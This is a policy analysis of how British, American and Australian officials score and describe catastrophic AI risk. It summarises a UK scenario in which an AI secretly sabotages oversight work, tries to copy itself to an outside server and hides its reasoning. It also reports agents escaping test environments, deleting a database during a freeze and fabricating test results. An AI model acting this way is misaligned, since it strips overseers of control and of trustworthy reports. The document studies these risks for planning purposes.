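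The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has set out its own trajectories for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The last three correspond roughly to the British ones. The British scenarios have no equivalent of a stall, since even their lowest capability score assumes AI substantially better than in 2026. The OECD's trajectories are mainly about what AI will be able to do. The British scenarios are more useful for studying consequences, because they also cover who controls AI, whether it obeys them and what happens to jobs.

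### What happens in Take-Off

The Take-Off scenario begins in 2029, when the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds up sharply. A partnership between the US government and leading American companies controls the most advanced systems, and China, which has nationalised its AI industry, is close behind. As a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Britain gets limited access to the American systems several months after the US government.

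In this scenario, people gradually lose control, mostly by handing it to AI. During training, the leading system acquires unintended goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and its operators don't notice. The people in charge fear losing the race, so they dismiss safety concerns and give the AI significant control over critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. By this stage its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check.

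Something similar happens in ordinary workplaces. Staff formally have the final say on big decisions, but they almost always approve AI recommendations that they struggle to understand. This gives the systems more room to pursue their own goals.

In the real incidents of summer 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments or got into other organisations' systems. In the Take-Off scenario, the AI system has little need to do this because people have already given it access, so an emergency plan triggered by detecting an escape might never take effect.

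The scenario covers many institutions, some in more detail than others:

| Area | What happens in Take-Off |
|---|---|
| Economy | Growth returns to the rates of the post-war boom, but asset owners receive more and more of the gains |
| Jobs | Unemployment rises above recession levels, and half of the displaced workers find no new job |
| Finance, technology and professional services | These sectors adopt AI fastest |
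| Defence | AI makes the most important US procurement decisions, and rival states develop swarms of armed drones |
| Society | Many young people prefer AI companions to human friends, and opponents of AI hold mass protests |
| Britain's position | The country loses much of its influence because it can't compete |
| Critical systems | AI has significant control over them, but the scenario doesn't identify them |

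GO-Science describes the actual disaster only in a short outlook to 2040. To keep or gain power, AI systems could launch cyber attacks, misuse scientific knowledge, disrupt critical national infrastructure or persuade powerful people to help them. GO-Science adds that "in the most extreme case, this could pose an existential threat". It doesn't estimate deaths or costs, or say which infrastructure would fail or for how long. The new capabilities start in 2029, but the harm could come at any time in the following decade.

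Take-Off therefore stops roughly where a reasonable worst-case scenario would begin. Unlike the register's pandemic entry, it gives health officials no figures to plan with. A hospital manager can learn from it why an AI system might be untrustworthy, but not whether to prepare for two days or two months without computers. The scenario is more specific about jobs, probably because economists can compare job losses with past recessions, while there is no past loss of control of this kind to use as a comparison.

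### Stronger words about existential harm

In the first edition, officials were doubtful about existential risk. GO-Science wrote that many experts considered it very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. It treated superintelligence (AI that exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks) as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that was possible but not likely by 2030. The report's key findings did not include existential harm.

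The new finding in 2026 is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The earlier remark about very low likelihood is gone. However, "could" and "potentially" are compatible with almost any probability, and "without government intervention" limits the finding to a world in which governments do nothing. The new wording shows that officials had become more willing to name the danger, but not how likely they thought it was.

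Take-Off also tells a different story from its main predecessor, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". In the earlier scenario, a company launched a system that passed all the agreed safety checks, but evaluators could not tell whether it was safe or had recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. Most people were happy with AI, and the scenario scored 4 out of 5 for safety. Take-Off scores 1, and the reader knows from the start that the system is deceiving everyone.

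Officials became vaguer about biological weapons. In a 2023 scenario that they later merged into Take-Off, terrorist groups were using AI to develop bioweapons, and it seemed "only a matter of time" before a plot succeeded. The 2026 scenarios mention only "dual-use scientific capabilities" that could cause serious harm if misused. According to the glossary, this can include chemical and biological weapons, but someone who read only the scenario might not realise it. Officials don't explain the change, though they may have found the older wording alarming or too sensitive.

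### Scenarios without probabilities

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the report's scope. It reasons that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation cannot remove this uncertainty.

A single probability for a whole scenario would also mean very little, because each scenario contains dozens of details and the chance that all of them come true is close to zero. The future could combine parts of several scenarios, such as the job losses of Transformation Economy and the rogue systems of Open Frontier.

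Officials could still have given probabilities for parts of the scenarios. The three capability trajectories are best suited to this, because AI can be on only one of them in 2030. Experts could estimate the chance of each, with wide ranges, as they do for other unprecedented events in the register. In the first edition, officials made a rough judgement of this kind when they called superintelligence by 2030 possible but not likely.

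The scenarios can show officials what choices they face, but they have no probabilities attached, which makes it hard to set priorities. Suppose a department can afford either to keep hospitals able to run without AI or to retrain people who lose their jobs. The hospital work would matter most in Take-Off, and retraining in Transformation Economy. If Take-Off had a 0.1% chance and Transformation Economy a 20% chance, retraining would probably come first. If both had a 10% chance, the hospitals might come first.

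GO-Science recommends testing a policy against all five scenarios and looking for actions that help in several of them. This works well for cheap measures that are useful in almost every scenario, such as training staff to use AI safely. It works less well for an expensive measure that matters in only one scenario, because officials then have to decide how likely that scenario is. They may dismiss a scenario because it sounds strange, or overrate it because vivid detail can make a story seem more likely. If they don't record the probability they assign, expert panels can't challenge it as they can a score in the register.

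The advantage of leaving out probabilities is that officials can write about extreme outcomes. The register's rule against extremes might exclude a scenario like Take-Off, but a foresight scenario only has to be plausible, and experts can disagree about whether it is. In 2023, some experts thought the outcomes of the Knife Edge scenario were implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to plan for, and officials kept the scenario. If officials had needed to agree on a percentage first, they might have published something milder or nothing at all.

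### Scenarios without a British response

Officials also assume that the UK government introduces no new policies on AI. This lets a department add its own policy to a scenario and see how much difference that policy makes. The register's pandemic scenario leaves out government measures too.

GO-Science acknowledged in the first edition that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios therefore probably overstate some harms, but readers can't tell by how much or which existing measures would help. Unlike the pandemic entry, Take-Off doesn't list what a response would need. Planners can learn from it that AI could disrupt infrastructure, but not who would shut down the AI system or maintain the water supply.

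In Take-Off, the assumption has less effect on how people lose control, because an American partnership runs the leading system and Britain has little say over it. It matters more for the consequences in Britain, because Parliament could limit what AI systems may do in power stations and hospitals, whatever happened in the United States, and the scenario includes no such limits.

Officials don't always apply the assumption. In Augmented Growth, allied countries, including the Five Eyes, agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have acted. This makes the most reassuring scenario hard to compare with the others, since it goes well partly because of a policy they don't include.

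### Who has used them

GO-Science says departments have used the first set of scenarios widely and still ask for it regularly, but gives no figures. Thirteen departments and government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the new edition.

The Department of Health and Social Care provides the one detailed example. Its officials assumed AI would become highly capable and chose the three scenarios in which it does: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They extended each scenario further into the future and looked at its effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used the answers to refine the scenarios.

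The health department changed the meaning of security. In the original, security is about whether AI stays under control and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit it. The department instead used it to mean whether the rules could manage risk without making the country less competitive. This is a reasonable question for a department that buys technology, but officials could answer it without considering an AI system that deceives its operators. Even a department that chose the Take-Off scenario could therefore overlook that scenario's main danger.

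The example also covers only the method, with no mention of any plan, budget or rule that the health department changed as a result. It is good evidence that officials used the scenarios, but not that the scenarios changed a decision.

Some of the coverage outside government was for specialists. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article for civil servants, appeared three weeks after the report was published. It quoted the finding on existential harm and the passage about AI systems with concealed goals. The law firm Burges Salmon had summarised the first edition. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, posted a notice called *AI scenarios 2030* (2026) on the day the new edition came out. The notice described the report as exploring effects on security, geopolitics, the economy and society, but did not mention its discussion of losing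 control of AI.

Officials tested the first set of scenarios on members of the public. In 2023, the research company Thinks brought together 32 people in three places, and each person attended two workshops. Participants found the "Knife Edge" scenario hard to imagine and expressed fear most openly about it. One worried that AI would become smarter than people and get past security, and said, "That's not a risk worth taking." The participants preferred "AI Disappoints", in which progress was slow and most jobs survived. By the end, they agreed that safety mattered more than how capable or widely used AI became.

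It is hard to know how much the scenarios contributed to this. Participants were more worried than excited about AI before reading them, and the organisers told participants that the scenarios focused on risks. The workshops had only 32 participants and no similar group that received a general warning instead, so they can't show whether the scenarios' detail changed anyone's mind.

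## US threat assessments and the catastrophic risk report ordered by Congress

British officials left probabilities out of their AI scenarios. In 2022, the US Congress passed a law ordering a report on both the likelihood and the consequences of the worst disasters, including those that new technology could cause. The intelligence agencies also send Congress a yearly report on threats. The two reports have different authors and time horizons.

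| | Annual Threat Assessment | Global catastrophic risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021 | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 |
| Author | The intelligence agencies | The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), with analysis by the research organisation RAND |
| Frequency | Every year | Every ten years |
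| Time horizon | Mainly the next year | 30 years for the total risk |
| Dangers | Hostile states, terrorists, criminals, new technologies | Anything that could harm civilisation worldwide, including accidents |
| Likelihood | Words such as "probably" | Separate estimates of likelihood and consequences |

### How the threat assessment reaches Congress

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates American intelligence agencies such as the CIA. Its analysts write the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* with help from all the agencies. The 2026 assessment runs to just over 30 pages and covers information available up to 14 March 2026. The analysts publish their judgements but little of the evidence behind them, and they offer policymakers more detail in a classified setting.

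Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March, alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies. She addressed the equivalent House committee the next day (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Much of the document's value as a channel to legislators comes from these hearings, where members can question intelligence chiefs in public about anything it includes or omits.

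### AI in four editions

| Edition | Where AI appears | Main concerns | Dangers other than hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | With biotechnology, under new technologies | Technology spreading faster than rules for it | "Dangerous outcomes", with no examples |
| 2024 | Under disruptive technology | Deepfakes, computer viruses, chemical weapons, surveillance | "Unintended consequences", with examples that all involve people misusing AI |
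| 2025 | Mainly in the chapter on China | China's plan to lead in AI by 2030, and its use of AI for deception | No general discussion |
| 2026 | In a section of its own | Competition with China, advanced chips, AI in war | Keeping humans in control, and the "risk of AI autonomy" |

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment. In it, analysts wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes", but didn't name any of those outcomes. They also wrote that combining powerful computers, large datasets and machine learning could have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for the armed forces, business and research. The analysts were candid about their uncertainty, but they gave legislators nothing specific to plan for.

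A year later, ODNI (2024) dropped the phrase about dangerous outcomes and wrote instead about the difficulty of setting norms for civil liberties, privacy and ethics. In the same section, it listed "unintended consequences" that included deepfakes, misinformation, AI-written computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It also described China's use of AI for mass surveillance and reported that Russia was developing deepfakes that could fool experts.

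The Trump administration's first edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), had no section on technology. It grouped threats by actor, starting with criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the chapter on China, ODNI judged that the country "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its army probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. This structure has no obvious place for a danger that nobody intends, though it can include an accident if a rival state might be to blame. For example, the same chapter discusses whether research in China started the Covid-19 pandemic.

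The 2026 threat assessment has a section of about a page on AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the editions and found that AI was far more prominent than in the previous two years, but that coverage of its role in disinformation and election interference had almost disappeared. Several officials had raised these subjects at the 2024 hearing, where the head of the CIA described AI-generated videos meant to inspire attacks by lone extremists. Defense One linked the drop in coverage to a wider campaign by the administration and the Republican Party against efforts to police misinformation.

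AI-generated video became cheaper and more convincing between 2024 and 2026, so it would be hard to show that the threat shrank. Gabbard told senators that the 2026 assessment followed the order of priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. An AI danger can therefore enter or leave the assessment because an administration's priorities change. The questions in the hearings may follow the assessment, or the same political shift may have changed both.

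### Accidents and loss of control in the 2026 edition

Two sentences in the 2026 section directly address loss of control. In one, analysts write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, they warn that the military and intelligence uses they have listed need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Those uses include choosing targets, designing weapons and making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

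The warning about autonomy applies to American systems as much as to Chinese ones, so the assessment covers more than what rivals might do with AI. But neither sentence describes an event or specifies what kind of system might fail, what it would do or who would be hurt. The analysts also don't attach any of the probability words they use elsewhere.

Gabbard used stronger language in her prepared remarks to the Senate, which appear in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is close to what people usually mean by loss of control, because the machine itself is the threat. The only AI incident in the remarks involved human attackers, who in August 2025 used an AI tool in a data-extortion operation against governments, health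 services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One said China ran the operation, but Gabbard did not name a country in the prepared remarks.

The assessment covers some threats well beyond the coming year, its main focus, so that focus may not explain why it leaves out AI accidents. It projects that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discusses a quantum computer able to break today's encryption, though no country had built one. It explains that such a machine would defeat the codes that protect online transactions and expose financial, medical and government records. Analysts could have written a passage of the same length about an AI system that escapes control.

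A better explanation for why the 2026 assessment doesn't describe an AI accident is that intelligence agencies mostly study foreign threats, but this seems incomplete. American companies build many of the most capable AI systems, and an accident at one of them would be a matter for regulators or the police. Yet the assessment covers some domestic dangers, including attacks by lone extremists living in the United States. It also doesn't describe an accident with a Chinese AI system, which would fall well within the agencies' usual work.

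Analysts do write about accidents with other technologies. In part of a sentence in the section on weapons of mass destruction, they warn that advances in biotechnology could raise the chance of an unintentional release of pathogens. That section doesn't mention AI, although the 2024 edition had linked AI to new chemical weapons. The section on cyber attacks doesn't mention AI either, so readers have to infer the connection from a phrase in the AI section and Gabbard's remarks.

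The omission looked more serious after OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all reported, within six months of the hearing, that AI agents had entered systems they were not supposed to reach. Nobody died, and the incidents may not have met the agencies' standard for a direct and serious threat. But they happened within the year the assessment covered, and a legislator who relied on it would not have expected them.

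Some early criticism of the assessment concerned subjects other than AI. In The National Interest (2026), two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the analysis of cyber threats and hostile states but complained that the document "hedges on the most pressing threats", citing current cyber operations by adversaries, a crisis over Taiwan and the situation in Europe. In a reply, OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* observed that critics find the assessment too vague or too cautious almost every year. Restraint is reasonable for an agency that has to protect its sources and may be wrong in public. It is a weaker defence of the AI section, which lacks a description of what might happen that analysts could write without revealing secrets.

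### What Congress asked for in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines risks by their consequences rather than by a particular enemy. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

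If AI systems permanently took power from governments but left people alive, many who worry about AI would call that an existential catastrophe. It would not be one under the Act's definitions, because humanity would not be extinct. It would presumably still count as a global catastrophe, but the Act sets no threshold for deaths, cost or lost freedom that would settle the question.

A third definition, of catastrophic "threats", is broader and includes anything that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. AI agents that disabled a country's power grid for months could qualify, even if the rest of the world carried on normally. Officials could therefore study moderately severe AI disasters under the Act, as well as those that would end civilisation.

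The Act gives six examples of threats: nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change, enormous volcanic eruptions, collisions with asteroids or comets, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The last example doesn't mention AI, but the words "accidental" and "development" cover a system that causes harm without anyone wanting it to, even while a company is still testing it. The intelligence agencies' two sentences on human control are much narrower.

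The Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report that includes:

- expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for likelihood and consequences
- similar estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", with their uncertainties
- a list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
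- technical assessments, with explanations for readers who are not experts
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and of how to overcome those limits

This is the opposite of the British method in two respects. Officials who write the National Risk Register leave out highly unlikely extremes, while US officials have to list them. The British register also looks two or five years ahead, which makes slow or rare dangers look small.

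The longer period makes the probabilities much higher. An event with a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year has a chance of about 0.5% over five years and 3% over 30. A pandemic in the British register's 5–25% band would have a chance of roughly 26–82% over 30 years, again assuming a constant yearly chance. That assumption is acceptable for asteroids, which arrive at much the same rate in every century, but poor for AI, because nobody can test the systems that companies will build in the 2040s.

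### What changed between the bill and the law

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill in June 2022. Congress passed a heavily revised version that December. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have tied the assessment more closely to the President, the intelligence agencies and the government's emergency plans.

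| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with a committee of senior officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA |
| Intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence sits on the committee | The director is not among the named partners |
| Early warning | A review of intelligence collection and warning systems | No such review |
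| Frequency | One assessment | One every ten years |
| Forecast of trends | 30 years | Ten years |
| Secrecy | An unclassified report, with an optional classified annex | No rule |
| Use of the findings | Within 180 days, a report on whether the government could keep working through the assessed disasters, with a budget proposal | No such report |
| Strategy for protecting civilians | Due within one year | No deadline |

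The law improved on the original bill by making the assessment recurring, but most of the other changes weakened the bill. An alarming assessment would originally have led within six months to a review of the government's own plans and a request for money. Under the law, Congress receives the assessment, but no other duty depends on its findings.

Because the Director of National Intelligence isn't among the officials the Secretary must consult, the law also doesn't require the people who write about AI in the threat assessment every March to work with the people who estimate catastrophic risk. Intelligence analysts could still contribute, since the Secretary may consult anyone.

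The two documents also have different readers. The intelligence committees heard about the threat assessment in March 2026. The catastrophic risk report goes to the Senate committees on homeland security and armed services and the House committees on transport and armed services, and the law doesn't require a hearing on it. A senator on the intelligence committee could therefore ask Gabbard about machines that act against American interests without having received the government's longer study of the subject.

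### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND told readers about it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024. The Secretary's report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, so the public waited at least ten months past the deadline, although legislators may have seen a version earlier.

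The assessment has a chapter on AI where Congress had written "emerging technologies". It covers synthetic biology, which includes the design of new viruses, under pandemics. This division is sensible, but an attack with a virus that AI helped to design, one of the most widely discussed AI dangers, could belong in either chapter.

*Global Existential Risks*, by Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist known for his work on climate policy, appeared two weeks after the assessment. It called the assessment well done and welcomed its finding that climate change is not an existential risk. The passages Pielke quotes show how high the threshold for a global catastrophe can be. In them, Willis and colleagues cite an earlier report that defined a catastrophic health risk from climate change as one that kills a quarter of the population, which would be about 80 million Americans or two billion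 people worldwide. They found no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event of that size, and they expected total deaths over a century to fall short of it too.

By comparison, the pandemic that Britain's National Risk Register rates as catastrophic kills up to about 1.25% of the population, one-twentieth of a 25% loss. Two official documents can therefore use "catastrophic" for disasters of very different sizes, and a reader of both could easily misjudge them.

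The reasoning about climate change would be harder to apply to AI. Plenty of published work suggests that AI could kill a quarter of humanity or more, so AI would pass the test that climate change failed. But most of that work consists of arguments about systems that don't yet exist, while climate researchers can start from recorded temperatures, harvests and deaths. The standard of evidence could therefore affect AI's rating more than any single fact about AI. An assessor who only asks whether someone has described a route to mass death will rate AI as very dangerous, while one who wants measured evidence of each step will rate it much lower or decline to rate it.

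Willis and colleagues also separate the claims of climate activists from the evidence about climate risk. They accept that activists' concerns are genuine but don't treat them as objective assessments. That distinction is harder to make for AI, because some of the strongest warnings come from people who build the systems and have seen unpublished test results. Their warnings could be better informed than an outsider's but could also reflect a commercial interest in making the technology seem powerful.

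Pielke trusts the assessment partly because RAND's researchers wrote it at a distance from political appointees, and considers the National Climate Assessment, which the White House organised, less reliable. Independence probably protects analysts from pressure to reach a particular answer. It may also make the answer easier to ignore, since ministers and agency heads have less need to defend or act on a finding they did not write. For example, Pielke noticed that the President and several federal agencies had called climate change an existential threat, and that the government's own assessment disagreed without mentioning their statements.

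Pielke's post has a table covering all six dangers, and then he devotes the discussion to climate change, on which he had been writing for years. This is only one reader's response, but it suggests that readers of a document about many disasters may look up the danger they already argue about. An AI chapter in such a document might then reach mainly people already interested in AI.

Pielke mainly criticizes Congress for asking for updates too seldom, and would prefer a new assessment every year or two. The next report is due by December 2033. Little is likely to change for supervolcanoes before then, but a ten-year cycle is close to useless for AI. AI agents were breaking out of test environments less than two years after Willis and colleagues published. The Act lets the Secretary report more often, but nothing requires it.

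### The difficulty of a single figure for AI

Congress required an estimate of the total risk from all causes. The Secretary may leave out the estimate for a particular threat if it would not be feasible or credible, but the requirement for a total has no such exception. If experts can't give a credible figure for AI, they can't give a credible total either, unless AI's share of the risk is too small to matter to the total.

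Suppose experts put the combined 30-year risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes at a small fraction of 1%, and their estimates for AI range from 0.1% to 10%. Almost all the uncertainty in the total would then come from the AI estimates. A single average would not show this, and legislators might compare it with later averages as though it were a measurement.

AI also overlaps with the other dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers, describes AI as making existing risks worse, including cyber attacks and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophic pandemic, including a 1% chance of one that happens only because AI helped someone make the virus, and a separate 2% chance of an AI catastrophe without a pandemic. The figure for AI is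 then 2% or 3%, depending on whether experts count the AI-assisted pandemic under AI. If they count it under both AI and pandemics, the two figures add up to 7%, but the correct total is 6%.

A single figure for AI risk would also combine very different outcomes. A year without reliable electricity, a permanent loss of political power and human extinction could all count as catastrophic under the Act. They require different preparations, and people who agree on the likelihood of one may disagree about another. Separate ranges for each outcome would be more useful than one number and would fit the Act's requirement for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences.

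Without numbers, officials would have to rely on unstated estimates when they divide up a budget, as with Britain's AI scenarios. Even the low end of a probability range from 0.1% to 10% would justify some spending if the outcome were the death of billions of people, though such a wide range may look like an admission of ignorance.

RAND researchers later studied which measures would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, because it was uncertain how well the many existing safeguards and proposed policies would work. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts in AI and policy through an online Delphi study, a method that normally gathers opinions over several rounds and lets participants revise their answers. The harms they considered included cyber attacks, the misuse of AI to make bioweapons and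 loss of human control. A legislator choosing between bills may get more from such a comparison of measures than from an estimate of overall risk.

### Plans and exercises

The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex on catastrophic incidents to each plan that sets out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs. FEMA must then lead an exercise to test the strategy, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress.

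The exercise is due within a year of the annex, and the report within a year of the exercise. But the annex has no deadline, so the Secretary could delay the whole sequence indefinitely without missing a deadline. The original bill required the strategy within a year of enactment.

Planners have to make severe assumptions. The U.S. Code tells them to assume that:

- the disaster has destroyed several levels of critical infrastructure or taken them offline, possibly including transport, communications, energy, healthcare and water
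- state and local governments are in equal trouble or barely functioning
- the emergency exceeds what those governments can handle under existing disaster law
- the armed forces are busy with a conflict or unable to help much for some other reason

These assumptions would suit a serious AI disaster fairly well. If AI agents disabled power and communications across the country, planners would need ways to distribute food and water without phones, functioning city governments or many soldiers. The annex would be useful whether or not anyone had predicted the cause. The original bill also required planners to assume damage to the financial sector, but the final law does not. That would be a significant gap in an AI scenario, because people can't buy food if payments stop working.

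The Act is much less useful for ending an AI disaster. The strategy is about keeping civilians alive, and it isn't required to cover finding the cause and stopping it. That omission makes sense for an asteroid or a volcano, where the physical event is over before most of the relief work begins, but not for an AI system that is still running.

The annex doesn't have to draw on the risk assessment, so its existence would be weak evidence that the assessment had changed anything. FEMA could write a good plan for mass power failures without reading the chapter on AI. Stronger evidence would be an exercise in which AI agents cause the failures, a budget request that relies on the assessment's findings, or a bill that cites them, none of which the Act requires.

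The strategy must describe which legal authorities the government should use in a catastrophe. But the Act gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. If planners concluded that someone needed the power to order an AI company to shut down its systems, they would have to find it in another law or ask Congress to create it.

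## Scoring AI on a risk matrix in Australia and elsewhere

Australia has no public national risk assessment, so Australian officials have no government scores for comparing AI with floods or pandemics. In August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors published its own scores for AI in the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*. The charity used the method behind Britain's National Risk Register and asked 64 experts to judge five AI threats. The British government has never published scores like these for AI.

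### The experts and the five threats

*Horizon 2* (2025), the charity Good Ancestors' submission to the government's consultation on cyber security strategy, describes the 64 as experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The charity's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), adds that they came from leading universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither text explains how the charity chose them or how many people declined. Two of the three outside contributors quoted in the press release work on AI safety or governance. If the whole group had a similar mix, it was probably more worried about AI than experts in general.

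| Threat | What goes wrong | Good Ancestors' example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent pursues the right goal badly | An agent claims to have tested a system's security but made up the results |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently does something its user did not intend | An agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases |
| Open-weight misuse | People remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | Users turn a downloaded model to cyber attacks |
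| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives people expert knowledge of weapons or hacking | A model guides a novice through advanced hacking |
| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | A system rewrites its own code so that nobody can understand or control it |

For each threat, the experts estimated how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. Good Ancestors defined this as more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in economic cost. The financial threshold is low, at about 75 cents per Australian. The experts then separately judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

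The charity kept the British bands for deaths but renamed four of the five:

| Deaths | British label and score | Good Ancestors' label | Good Ancestors' cost band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Minor (1) | Limited | Under A$20 million |
| 9–40 | Limited (2) | Moderate | A$20–200 million |
| 41–200 | Moderate (3) | Significant | A$200 million–2 billion |
| 201–1,000 | Significant (4) | Severe | A$2–20 billion |
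| Over 1,000 | Catastrophic (5) | Catastrophic | Over A$20 billion |

A "significant" risk means 41–200 deaths in the Australian exercise and 201–1,000 in the British register, so anyone comparing the two has to use the death ranges rather than the labels.

### What the experts estimated

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected more than 40 deaths or A$200 million if it happened | Experts who expected a catastrophe if it happened | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
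|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The threats most experts thought likely were generally the ones they expected to do less damage. Unreliable agents are already common. In July 2025, for example, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes. Many such mistakes could add up to A$20 million even if none was a national emergency.

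The Good Ancestors team gave the results as percentages in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025). The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which they gave a 40–50% chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years. If it did, they expected 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year. They put the chance of loss of control at 10–20%, and their median estimate was that its impact would be catastrophic.

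These percentages are probably less exact than they look. The experts seem to have chosen among verbal categories such as "likely or probable", and the ranges match bands on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. If so, "10–20%" is the category that the middle expert picked rather than an average of 64 forecasts. The median impact rating for loss of control was "catastrophic", but only 54% of the experts chose that level, and the median would have fallen if about three of the 64 had picked a lower one.

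The experts' agreement that current measures are inadequate is striking, and it doesn't rely on anyone's forecast. But the finding is only as reliable as the AI specialists' knowledge of Australian law and the lawyers' knowledge of AI. It also doesn't show what the government should do, since an expert who calls the measures inadequate could want a new law, a technical institute or a better emergency plan.

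### Two threats on the British matrix

On Britain's five-by-five matrix, a 10–20% chance of loss of control over five years falls in the 5–25% column, the fourth of five, and a catastrophic impact falls in the top row. Loss of control would therefore share a box with a pandemic and the failure of the water supply.

The 40–50% estimate for access to dangerous capabilities covers five years. Using AI to build a weapon is a malicious act, which the British method assesses over two years. If the yearly chance is constant, the two-year equivalent is about 18–24%, which puts the threat one column to the left of the right-hand column, for risks above 25%. Its 201–1,000 deaths put it in the fourth row, the same row as terrorist attacks in public places.

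| | Loss of control | Access to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' estimate over five years | 10–20% | 40–50% |
| Period under British rules | Five years, if nobody intends it | Two years |
| Estimate over that period | 10–20% | About 18–24% |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 4 |
| Impact score | 5 | 4 |

The true two-year figure may be lower still. AI models are improving quickly, so more of the danger probably comes late in the five-year period.

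The impact score is also a problem, because Good Ancestors described the deaths from dangerous capabilities as a yearly toll, while the British register scores a single event. A thousand deaths a year from many small attacks would be a serious national problem, but British officials would probably class it as a chronic risk and leave it off the matrix.

### The comparison with pandemics

In The Strategist, the Good Ancestors team wrote that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. Both risks fall in the same cell of the matrix, but their likelihoods refer to events of different severity. Britain's 5–25% is the chance of its pandemic scenario, in which up to 840,000 people die. The experts' 10–20% is the chance that loss of control passes a much lower threshold, which an escaped AI agent would meet if it cost Australian businesses A$21 million and hurt nobody.

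A fair comparison needs the chance that loss of control kills more than 1,000 people or costs more than A$20 billion. The survey doesn't give that chance, but it would depend on how many of the cases that pass the low threshold become catastrophic. Suppose the chance of passing the low threshold is 15%. If half of those cases were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 7.5%, and loss of control would stay in the pandemic column. If one in ten were, the chance would be 1.5%, and loss of control would move one column to the left.

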